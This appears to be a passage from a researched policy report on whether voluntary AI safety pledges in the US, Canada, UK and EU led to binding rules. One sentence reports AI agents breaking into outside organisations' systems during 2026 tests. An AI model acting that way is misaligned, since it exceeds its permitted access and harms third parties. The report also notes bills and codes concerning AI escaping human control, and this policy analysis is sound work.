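President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and 448 days after Biden signed it. The order was entry (ggg) in a long list of revoked orders, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by Counsel Stack.

Revoking an order doesn't automatically undo what agencies have already done under it. A new order of 23 January therefore instructed the president's advisers to review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that followed from the old one (Federal Register, 2025). It also called for an AI action plan but did not replace the old reporting duty.

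The revocation relieved companies of a reporting obligation that was only partly in place. Commerce was no longer instructed to collect regular reports, and the proposed rule never bound anyone. Companies that had answered the 2024 survey had already given the government their information. NIST's guidance had always been optional, so companies had no duty to follow it before or after the revocation.

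The legal power to survey companies also survived the revocation. Commerce based its proposal on the Defense Production Act and a 2012 executive order that delegated the president's powers under the act. As long as the act remains in force, a president could order another survey without waiting for Congress.

Commerce kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". On 5 May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that developers may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. These versions let testers measure a model's knowledge of subjects it would normally refuse to discuss, such as weapons.

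These agreements brought the number of companies with testing deals to five, counting Anthropic and OpenAI. One of the five was xAI, which had stayed out of Biden's pledges. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* says the government had renegotiated the earlier deals to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, which the order of 23 January had requested. A new administration could therefore reshape the testing programme without consulting Congress or the public. It also chose to keep and expand the programme, although Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, had told FedScoop after the 2024 election that "compliance and safety will be deprioritized" under Trump.

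### Where the pledges stood afterwards

The 2023 pledges were never part of the order, so revoking it did not affect them. The Biden White House evidently didn't think the order had satisfied the pledges' expiry clause, because it accepted Apple's signature in July 2024, nine months after issuing the order. After Trump revoked it, no remaining federal rule could plausibly have ended the pledges.

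Companies were less definite. Between the November 2024 election and the revocation, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia's spokesperson said its position hadn't changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Amazon, OpenAI and Salesforce offered general statements about cooperation or trustworthy AI that didn't answer the question. IBM said it would keep advocating policy that avoided "burdensome regulations", and gave mandatory third-party audits as an example. The article quotes no reply from the other seven, including Google, Meta and Apple.

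Vague answers to a reporter show how little signatories had to explain to anyone, but not that companies had stopped testing their models. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought it unlikely that they would stop investing in the areas the pledges covered. In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, asked Amazon's press office for a statement on its AI pledges. A spokeswoman replied that they were still waiting for information because of staff absences, and promised a response the following week. Under the proposed Commerce rule, a company in the same position would have had a legal deadline.

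Anthropic's case drew the most attention. In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from a web page formerly called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments", which the company had set up to show its progress. Promises to share information on risks and to research bias were gone, while a later pledge on sexual abuse imagery remained. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the removal was unintentional and that "we continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments". A few months earlier, Anthropic had declined to confirm to FedScoop that it was still following them.

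The incident is weak evidence that Anthropic abandoned its promises, since the company promptly reaffirmed them. It is better evidence that the government had stopped paying attention to the pledges, because it was a private group that noticed the change. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* labels each safety practice with the commitments it relates to. The labels on testing, security and public reports include the G7 code and the Seoul commitments, among others, but not the White House pledges of 2023. Since the Seoul text repeats those eight promises almost word for word, the company may have changed which document it cites without changing what it promises.

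### Would a statute have lasted?

The pledges arguably led to the wrong kind of rule, because a president can cancel an executive order in a day, while only Congress can repeal a statute. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, beneath which the US Code prints the note recording the order's revocation, remained law through two changes of president. But that act mostly coordinates federal research, so few people had a reason to oppose it. A law requiring companies to report their safety tests would have faced stronger opposition.

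The Defense Production Act fits this argument less well. The reporting duty was based on that statute from the beginning. The act remained in force after the order was revoked, but the duty ended because the act allows a president to demand information without requiring him to. For the duty to last under a hostile administration, a statute would have had to require the reports itself and leave officials little discretion over whether to collect them. Even then, an administration could have declined to enforce it.

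A finished regulation might have been a middle course, because repealing one normally requires a new proposal and another round of public comments, which takes months. If Commerce had issued its rule early in 2024, the rule would probably have outlived the order for a time. By September it was too late for that protection, because Congress can overturn recent regulations by a simple majority with the president's signature. The Congress that met in January 2025 could have cancelled a final rule issued that autumn. The slow start therefore did as much damage as the choice of an executive order.

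CAISI, meanwhile, kept testing models without a statute requiring companies to take part, because the new administration found the work useful and companies were willing. So a federal measure could last without a statute if the next president wanted it. Only a statute could have preserved the reporting duty, which he didn't want. It is unclear whether Congress could ever have passed one. Despite Schumer's hopes, it had not done so when its term ended in January 2025.

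### The four questions

The government announced a binding successor to the voluntary deals, and Biden signed the promised order in autumn 2023. The legislation that officials had promised alongside it did not follow.

A binding rule took effect briefly, but its scope was narrow. Commerce compelled some companies to answer a survey about testing and security, but it never compelled them to test models, secure weights or publish reports. As of 4 December 2026, the order behind the survey is no longer in force.

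The order's list of dangers is too close to the deal's to be a coincidence. But the same White House produced both texts, and it was already preparing the order when it announced the companies' pledges. The deal probably didn't cause the order, though it may have made it easier to issue, since companies could hardly object to describing tests they had just promised to run. If so, the deal was a bridge mainly in the sense that it covered the 101 days until the order was issued.

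The voluntary pledges don't seem to have played a part in the end of Executive Order 14110. Trump had vowed to repeal it before he took office, and his order of 23 January set out a policy of promoting AI "free from ideological bias", as quoted by People of Color in Tech. Omaar objected to the Commerce rule's thresholds, and IBM complained of burdensome regulation without claiming that the pledges made it unnecessary. The federal government was left with voluntary promises and voluntary testing because a new president had revoked the order.

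## Canada and the United Kingdom: promised laws that did not pass

The Canadian and British governments each promised a law to replace a voluntary deal, and by 4 December 2026 neither had passed one. The American reporting duty existed until Trump revoked it, but the Canadian and British duties never took effect. The deals may have contributed to this by making the laws seem less urgent. But both countries also changed prime ministers during these years and faced an American government hostile to AI regulation.

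### Canada's code of conduct

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's industry minister, launched the code in Montréal on 27 September 2023. The Government of Canada's press release, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023), called it a "critical bridge between now and when that legislation would be coming into force". The legislation was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of Bill C-27.

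Mark Schaan, a senior official in Champagne's department, told a parliamentary committee that "the code is not regulation and the code will not be regulation", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He called it a bridge until regulation was in place, and said companies that started assessing and reducing their risks before then would be well prepared for the law. The department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), wrote in its public *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* that officials expected the regulations under AIDA to "address similar issues" to the code. The White House's expiry clause was similar but did not name an act.

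The code has separate measures for developers, who build a system, and managers, who run it. Developers should red-team a system, test it in many contexts before release, assess how people might misuse it and keep a database of incidents. If the public can use the system, its developer should also commission an outside audit before release, publish the system's abilities and limits, describe the types of training data and provide a free way to detect the system's output. Managers watch for harm once the system is running. If a chatbot gave inaccurate health advice, its manager could adjust the safeguards or report the problem to the developer, who would update the system if necessary.

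The outside audit and the description of training data go further than anything in the White House commitments. The Canadian code is looser in other respects. It has a general measure on cybersecurity but none on protecting unreleased model weights, and it doesn't list dangers, such as biological weapons, for red-teamers to look for. Baldridge and Sandhu, in *Uncovering gaps in Canada's Voluntary Code of Conduct for generative AI*, criticised the lack of a data quality standard and of regular reporting to the government about datasets. They also noted that ISED had dropped a draft measure asking developers to give a meaningful explanation of how they built a system.

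A bigger weakness was that many major AI developers did not sign. ISED (2023) lists 46 signatories, including the bank CIBC, Mastercard, a charity for blind people and Quebec's real estate broker regulator. In its FAQ, ISED gave ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as good examples of systems that should follow the code, but their developers (OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta) are not on the list. Neither are Microsoft and Anthropic. The main exception is Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models. Like IBM and Salesforce, it had also signed the White House commitments two weeks earlier.

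OpenAI hadn't signed Canada's voluntary code, so a member of Parliament who worried about ChatGPT had little reason to feel reassured by it. This makes it less likely that the code worked as a substitute for a law. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation most when a whole industry took part.

### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

According to the law firm Fasken (2025), AIDA would have set up a framework for AI systems used in commercial activities. Most of its duties would have fallen on whoever was responsible for a "high-impact" system. As introduced in June 2022, the bill would have required them to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased output, check that their measures worked, publish a plain-language description of the system, and tell the minister if it caused serious harm. The government said it was most concerned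 with systems that affect health, safety and human rights, but it left the legal definition of "high-impact" to later regulations.

Critics objected to that gap. The lawyer David Fraser called AIDA "half-baked" and "just the skeleton of a law" in National Magazine's *Death on the order paper*. According to Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, others complained that the government had attached AIDA to a bill mainly about privacy without significant consultation beforehand. ISED prepared the voluntary code more openly, hearing from 92 respondents in about six weeks in the summer of 2023.

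Under the government's plan, the code would have had to serve as a bridge until well after AIDA became law, because so much depended on regulations. ISED planned separate regulations for general-purpose systems, the kind the code covered, and promised broad public consultation before they took effect. Baldridge and Sandhu reported in 2023 that people expected the bill to become law in early 2024.

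The House of Commons approved Bill C-27 at second reading in April 2023 and sent it to the industry and technology committee, where partisan wrangling stalled it, according to The Wire Report's *Four cyber bills dead as Parliament prorogued* (2025). The committee was still going through the bill clause by clause when the Governor General prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025, at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request. Prorogation ends a session and cancels every unfinished bill. To revive one, a government has to start again with three readings in each house, as Blakes' *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025) explains. An election followed on 28 April 2025.

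There is little sign that the code slowed the bill. Two bills unrelated to the code, on cybersecurity and online harms, died on the same day. An earlier version of C-27's privacy reform had died when the government called an election in 2021, two years before the code existed. In January 2025 lawyers and campaigners blamed party conflict, weak drafting and the prorogation for the bill's failure. The code may still have made ministers more patient with the committee, but the delay can be explained without that.

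### What Ottawa proposed instead

The prorogation ended AIDA, but the Liberals remained in government after the election and could have introduced a better version. Instead, on 4 June 2026, they published *AI for All*, a five-year strategy with $2.3 billion in new and expanded funding and no general AI statute. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the strategy suggests that there will be "no near-term return to AIDA" and that the government prefers narrower tools such as privacy law, standards and certification. According to another Mondaq commentary, the strategy is closer to the American approach than to the European Union's.

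CityNews' *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026) describes two bills that followed within days. Bill C-34, on online safety, would ban children under 16 from many social media platforms and give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. These companies would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content, and have a plan for users who talk about suicide, self-harm or violence. Bill C-36, on privacy, would require organisations to be open about automated decisions that significantly affect people, with fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue for the worst offences. A new regulator would enforce both laws, but the government expects setting it up to take 18 months, so they are unlikely to be fully in place before 2028.

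C-34 comes closer to the code's subject, and the first of the Mondaq commentaries compares its treatment of chatbots to what AIDA would have done. The bill would require chatbot companies to write safety plans and keep records for a regulator, but it is about what chatbots say to their users, especially children. It wouldn't require developers to red-team a new model to see whether it could help with a cyberattack, or to have it audited before release. C-36 is even further from the code's subject, so neither bill would set binding rules on the matters the code covers.

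American pressure may have helped to keep AIDA off the agenda, though the evidence is indirect. The day before publishing the AI strategy, the government said it would direct its broadcasting regulator to back down from a decision to triple what streaming companies such as Netflix pay towards Canadian programmes. American film studios and the US ambassador had both objected to the increase. The government was thus willing to give way on a digital rule, but CityNews doesn't connect this with AI. The government had also just watched a complicated AI bill fail, and its strategy emphasised growth and adoption. These reasons are enough to explain why it left AIDA off the agenda.

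The code stayed in place after AIDA failed to pass, though nobody seems to have decided that it should be permanent. A June 2026 copy of ISED's FAQ, from 17 months after the prorogation, still said that Parliament was considering AIDA and that the code was a bridge to regulations under it.

In September 2026, Canada was one of more than 20 countries that backed a Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Canada's own code on the subject was voluntary, and the strategy its government had published three months earlier contained no such requirement.

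### The testing agreement at Bletchley Park

The British deal covered only the testing of new models by governments. On 2 November 2023, at the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, nine companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to submit frontier models for government safety evaluations before release, according to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025). Britain had set up an AI Safety Institute to do this testing, but the institute has no power to make companies take part. It examines what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, then reports its findings to the developer.

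In a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate AI, partly because he didn't want to stifle innovation and partly because nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. But he also said that companies shouldn't mark their own homework. His alternative to a law was government testing, which would help officials learn about the technology and give companies an outside check.

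Sunak's argument about understanding was only a reason to postpone a law, and it should have weakened as the institute gained experience. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, as Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament (Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025)). His argument about innovation doesn't weaken with experience, because a government can make it at any time.

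### Labour's promise

In February 2024 Peter Kyle, technology spokesman for Britain's opposition Labour Party, said his party would "move from a voluntary code to a statutory code", according to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*. Companies would have to tell the government when they planned to build systems above a certain level of capability, test them under independent oversight and hand over the results. Kyle's reason was that politicians had acted too late on social media. Critics of the White House commitments had made the same comparison.

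Labour's manifesto for the election that July promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for the parliamentary session, the new government said more cautiously that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November 2024 Kyle, by then technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year. According to Jackson, a central aim of the bill was to make companies keep their voluntary agreements on testing before release. This would have turned the Bletchley deal itself into law, an unusually direct bridge from a voluntary deal to regulation.

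Ministers had said a draft bill would be ready at the end of 2024, and they later announced a consultation for autumn 2025, but Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) reported that neither had appeared by March 2026. Kyle had left the technology post in September 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in January 2026, Narayan declined to speculate about future legislation and said the great majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". Under that approach, a health regulator would deal with a medical AI tool and a financial regulator with one that assesses loans. It does not cover the subject of the promised bill, which was the testing of general models before anyone has decided what to use them for.

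### Why the British bill stalled

In early 2025, the reason most often given for the delay was that ministers wanted to please the Trump administration. Jackson reported that unnamed Labour sources had told *The Guardian* ministers would hold the bill back until at least the summer for this reason. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons technology committee, said her committee had asked the science minister whether criticism of European regulation by Vice President J.D. Vance and Elon Musk had caused the delay. Two government decisions in February 2025 fit this account: it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and it joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit. The explanation is plausible, but anonymous sources and the timing of these decisions don't prove it.

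Britain's promised AI law also stalled for domestic reasons. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blames "competing priorities". Arguments over AI and copyright took up much of Parliament's attention during the passage of a separate data bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The government had also made AI central to its plans for economic growth. It never published a draft of the AI law, so weak drafting, which hurt AIDA, can't explain the British case.

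In September 2025, almost two years after Bletchley, City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reported polling in which three-quarters of the public wanted the institute to have statutory powers. A lack of public demand therefore doesn't explain the UK's failure to pass a law either. The deal may have reassured ministers, but most of the public evidently still didn't think voluntary testing was enough.

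The deal may also have slowed the law by giving Britain access to models that it didn't want to lose. No major frontier developer is based in Britain, so the institute depends on American companies to grant access and on the American government not to object. Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, said in September 2026 that Britain's "special access" to American models was partly why it would want to stay in step with Washington, according to Hughes in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He was explaining why Britain hadn't signed the Finnish-led declaration, which he thought it should sign, and not why it had no AI bill. But the same reasoning applies to a bill, since passing one could annoy those who grant the access.

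The British institute's access to new models proved insecure that month. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The institute acknowledged that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* presented this as a resumption after an American block. However, ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

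A statute would have solved only part of this problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would find it much harder to make an American company hand over an unreleased model if the US government objected.

### The British position in late 2026

Pressure for a law grew after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during tests that summer. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, described the incidents to Parliament on 7 September and set out the government's response, but he didn't announce a frontier AI bill. The next day the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his own bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that could seriously damage national security by getting round or overpowering human authorities. The government refused to support it but was "exploring" narrower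 measures, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights then called for a new AI bill. Almost three years after the voluntary testing agreement at Bletchley, a Commons committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss whether the law should require them to submit models for independent testing.

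In his October speech Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and to consider stronger protections. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Ministers did intend to pass a bill on cyber security and resilience, which would require data centres and essential services such as hospitals and water companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. They planned to amend it to cover AI incidents, but Polo warned that the reporting duty might fall only on the victims.

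On 30 November Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that year, told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency, with independent experts checking how developers manage risk. He hopes to sign it at a summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In the meantime he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluating their models. The statement announcing these plans mentions no frontier AI bill, so his near-term plan was still voluntary testing.

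### The four questions in Ottawa and London

| Question | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government announce a binding successor? | Yes. It had introduced AIDA 15 months before the code. | Sunak's government did not. Labour promised one in opposition and again in office. |
| Is a binding rule on the same matters in force on 4 December 2026? | No | No |
| Can one trace a rule to the deal? | There is no rule to trace. | There is no rule to trace, but the promised bill would have made the testing agreement compulsory. |
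| Did anyone use the deal as an argument against the rule? | No clear case | Sunak offered testing as an alternative to early legislation. Later ministers pointed to the institute when asked for a bill. |

In Canada, the planned law influenced the voluntary code. Schaan told the committee that the code used the same general headings as the document the government had published to explain AIDA. The code could have helped the bill by getting companies used to the bill's requirements, but few of the companies that mattered most had signed, and the committee was stuck on other disputes. The code was meant as a bridge to regulation, and it became a substitute only by default, after the government had given up on the law.

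The British case is more mixed, because ministers did cite the voluntary arrangement when they defended having no law. In July 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked whether an AI bill would give everyone more clarity. The minister replied that the country was "extremely fortunate to have the AI Security Institute", which could advise on risks, and that the government would act if it found gaps in the law (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Narayan had also cited the institute's work in his written answer that January. Neither minister claimed that voluntary testing made a law unnecessary, and both relied more on the argument for regulating AI where people use it. But without the institute, the lack of a bill would have been harder to defend.

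The government also used the possibility of a law to support the deal. According to Hughes, British officials told developers in September 2026 that they expected full visibility of new models, and threatened legislation to ensure it. Such a threat can keep a voluntary deal working for a time, but by then companies had seen ministers promise a bill for more than two years without publishing one.

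## The European Union: a voluntary code inside a binding law

The European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before any company signed the White House commitments. The 2023 deals therefore didn't produce the Act, but they played a part in a late dispute over whether it should place duties on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The 2021 proposal barely dealt with such models. It regulated AI mainly by use, with strict duties for purposes such as hiring and policing, and that approach looked incomplete once ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

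### "Mandatory self-regulation"

By November 2023 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. Parliament wanted binding rules for foundation models, as general-purpose models were then usually called. On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing such rules. They preferred "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023).

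Developers would have had to write a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities and limits, based on "best practices within the developers community". Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* adds that they would have published the results of bias studies and the model's intended uses. A European body could have written guidelines and checked the cards. Euractiv (2023) reported that penalties would come only after systematic breaches of the codes and a "proper" analysis of what had gone wrong. A developer could at first have ignored its code without penalty, so the scheme was less binding than the word "mandatory" suggests.

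The governments argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said Europe had to regulate only applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". British ministers later used much the same argument to defend having no general AI bill. The argument works well for a tool with one purpose but less well for a general model, because a hospital or bank that buys access can't see how the developer trained it or test whether it could help somebody design a pathogen. The governments also had a commercial motive, since two European developers, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, had pressed for lighter rules.

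The paper relied on the G7's voluntary code, which G7 leaders had adopted 19 days earlier. Agence Europe's *Incident reporting, transparency and risk mitigation* describes it as eleven points of guidance for organisations that develop, deploy or use advanced AI. They cover mostly the same subjects as the White House commitments, including testing, security and public reports, and add measures on personal data and intellectual property. France, Germany and Italy, all G7 members, wanted Europe's codes of conduct to follow the same principles.

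But the G7 code was a stopgap, and the three governments were citing it as a reason not to adopt its successor. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that they proposed self-regulation "for the interim period", so their own scheme was arguably temporary too. Yet there would have been no penalties until companies had misbehaved systematically, so the interim period might never have ended.

A Parliament official told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war". Parliament could block the whole Act. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, had said three days earlier that leaving foundation models to later measures was "not the desired scenario". On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government to object to the paper.

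On 8 December, negotiators reached a deal that kept binding duties, with fairly light ones for all general-purpose models and safety duties only for the most capable. They probably compromised because neither Parliament nor the Council could pass the Act alone and European elections were due the following June. Parliament got its duties into the statute, and France, Germany and Italy got codes that companies could use to show they complied with it.

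### What the Act requires

Article 53 of the final Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties, which are legally binding in Europe, largely match the checkable White House promises.

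The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission set up the AI Pact, in which companies promised to start complying with the AI Act before its obligations took effect. More than 100 had signed by September 2024, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their three core pledges were to adopt an AI governance strategy, identify which of their systems the Act might class as high-risk, and teach their staff about AI. The pact was meant as a bridge, because it prepared companies for a statute that already existed and had fixed starting dates. But its core pledges did not specifically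 cover testing frontier models or securing their weights, so it was not a bridge to regulation in those areas.

### How the code of practice works

Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. According to heise online's *AI regulation*, lawmakers thought a statute was unsuitable for such details because models and their problems vary widely. The Act therefore provides for a code of practice to supply them.

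The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, organised the work but appointed independent experts to write the code. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, including AI developers, academics, campaign groups and national authorities. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists nine chairs and vice-chairs of the groups that produced it. Companies commented on the drafts, as other participants did, but didn't write them, so the complaint about closed-door bargaining in Washington applies less here.

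*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, divides the code into three chapters. The transparency chapter is largely a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter covers matters such as not collecting training data from piracy sites. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk, and describes a procedure that covers a model's whole life.

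A provider first adopts a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" (commitment text as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). It then lists the risks to assess for a particular model, always including loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The provider tests the model for each risk, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with risk levels it defined in advance. If the risk is acceptable, the provider can go ahead, with safeguards on the model and protection for the weights. Before release it sends the AI Office a report explaining its reasoning. Afterwards it monitors the model and reports serious incidents, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

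Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments of 2024, but a comparison of individual clauses turns up differences in both directions.

| Duty | Seoul commitments | EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one before the next summit | Adopt one, keep it up to date and give the AI Office an unredacted copy |
| Stopping | Don't develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't keep risk below the company's thresholds | Proceed only if risk is acceptable by the company's own criteria; otherwise restrict, withdraw or hold back the model |
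| Outside testers | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Use independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or no qualified evaluator is available |
| Public information | Publish the framework and report on progress, except where this would raise risks or reveal sensitive commercial information | Publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk |

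The code is stricter than the Seoul deal on outside testing, and it gives a regulator the full documents. It may be weaker for the public, because the Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks by default and the code doesn't require that. The two are nearly the same on stopping, since both leave the criteria to the provider. However, the AI Office can dispute a provider's decision under the code, while nobody had the standing to do so under the Seoul deal.

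### What a signature changes

A company must obey Articles 53 and 55 whether or not it signs the code, but signing affects how it proves that it complies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that signatories may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, and that the Commission will focus on checking whether they follow it. A non-signatory must show that its own measures meet the law, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the code point by point. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. In practice, a non-signatory will probably still have to explain its measures by reference to the code.

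Heise online notes that a signatory to the code can still face proceedings if its measures prove inadequate. The Commission must, though, consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis written during the drafting. Signatories can leave at any time, but they lose the easier route and must still meet all their duties under the Act.

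The code could become less voluntary, because the Act lets the Commission give it "general validity" across the EU. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* suggests that this might bind companies that never signed, though the Act doesn't define the term. The code may also be temporary, since providers can rely on it only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official technical specification for meeting the law. The White House commitments have a similar expiry clause, but the Act's duties remain in force after the code lapses.

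### Did the drafting weaken the duties?

Campaign groups pressed the drafters to make assessment by outsiders compulsory, while companies argued that the code shouldn't demand anything beyond the Act. Some changes benefited the companies. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped key performance indicators, which would have given the regulator fixed measures of whether a company had kept each commitment. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected that the same draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final text also had fewer safety commitments, 10 compared with 16 in that draft.

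The count is weak evidence, since drafters can merge two commitments without removing anything. The loss of the indicators is more serious because the AI Office must rely on its own judgement, much as the researchers who scored the White House commitments had to. According to the third draft, the drafters made the reporting duties more precise instead, so that the AI Office would at least have detailed information to judge.

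A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu defending the safety chapter concedes that it involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". The point about legal constraints has some force, because a code meant to explain a statute can't freely add to it. Industry wasn't satisfied either. In July 2025, Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom, a German technology association, complained in heise online that providers would constantly have to look for new risks and that the code defined risks to fundamental rights and society ambiguously. Her complaint suggests that the drafters hadn't removed those risks altogether. The final text probably gives a regulator less to measure than the early drafts did, but it is still more demanding than any of the 2023 deals.

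### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had wanted lighter rules in 2023, are also on the list. Eight of the sixteen organisations that made the Seoul commitments at the summit signed the full code. China's Zhipu.ai and South Korea's Naver and Samsung are among the eight that did not.

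Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The company said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. xAI must prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, neither of which was backed by a regulator. That fits the suspicion that some companies prefer promises nobody can enforce, but Kaplan objected to the code's content, and Bitkom had raised a similar objection. Meta's refusal also changed less than it would have under a purely voluntary deal, because Meta still had to meet the Act's requirements and lost only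 the simpler way of showing compliance that the code offered.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, examine models, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU.

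It sent its first requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had taken no part in informal talks with the AI Office. The duty to publish these summaries had applied to new models for a year by then, so a binding rule without enforcement was evidently not enough for some companies.

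It is not entirely clear whether companies had to answer the requests. According to Mondaq, they were legally binding, and a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined for ignoring one. But Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and the Commission can also make a request by formal decision, which is stronger. It seems safest to say that these were formal requests backed by possible fines, and that the Commission began with the milder form.

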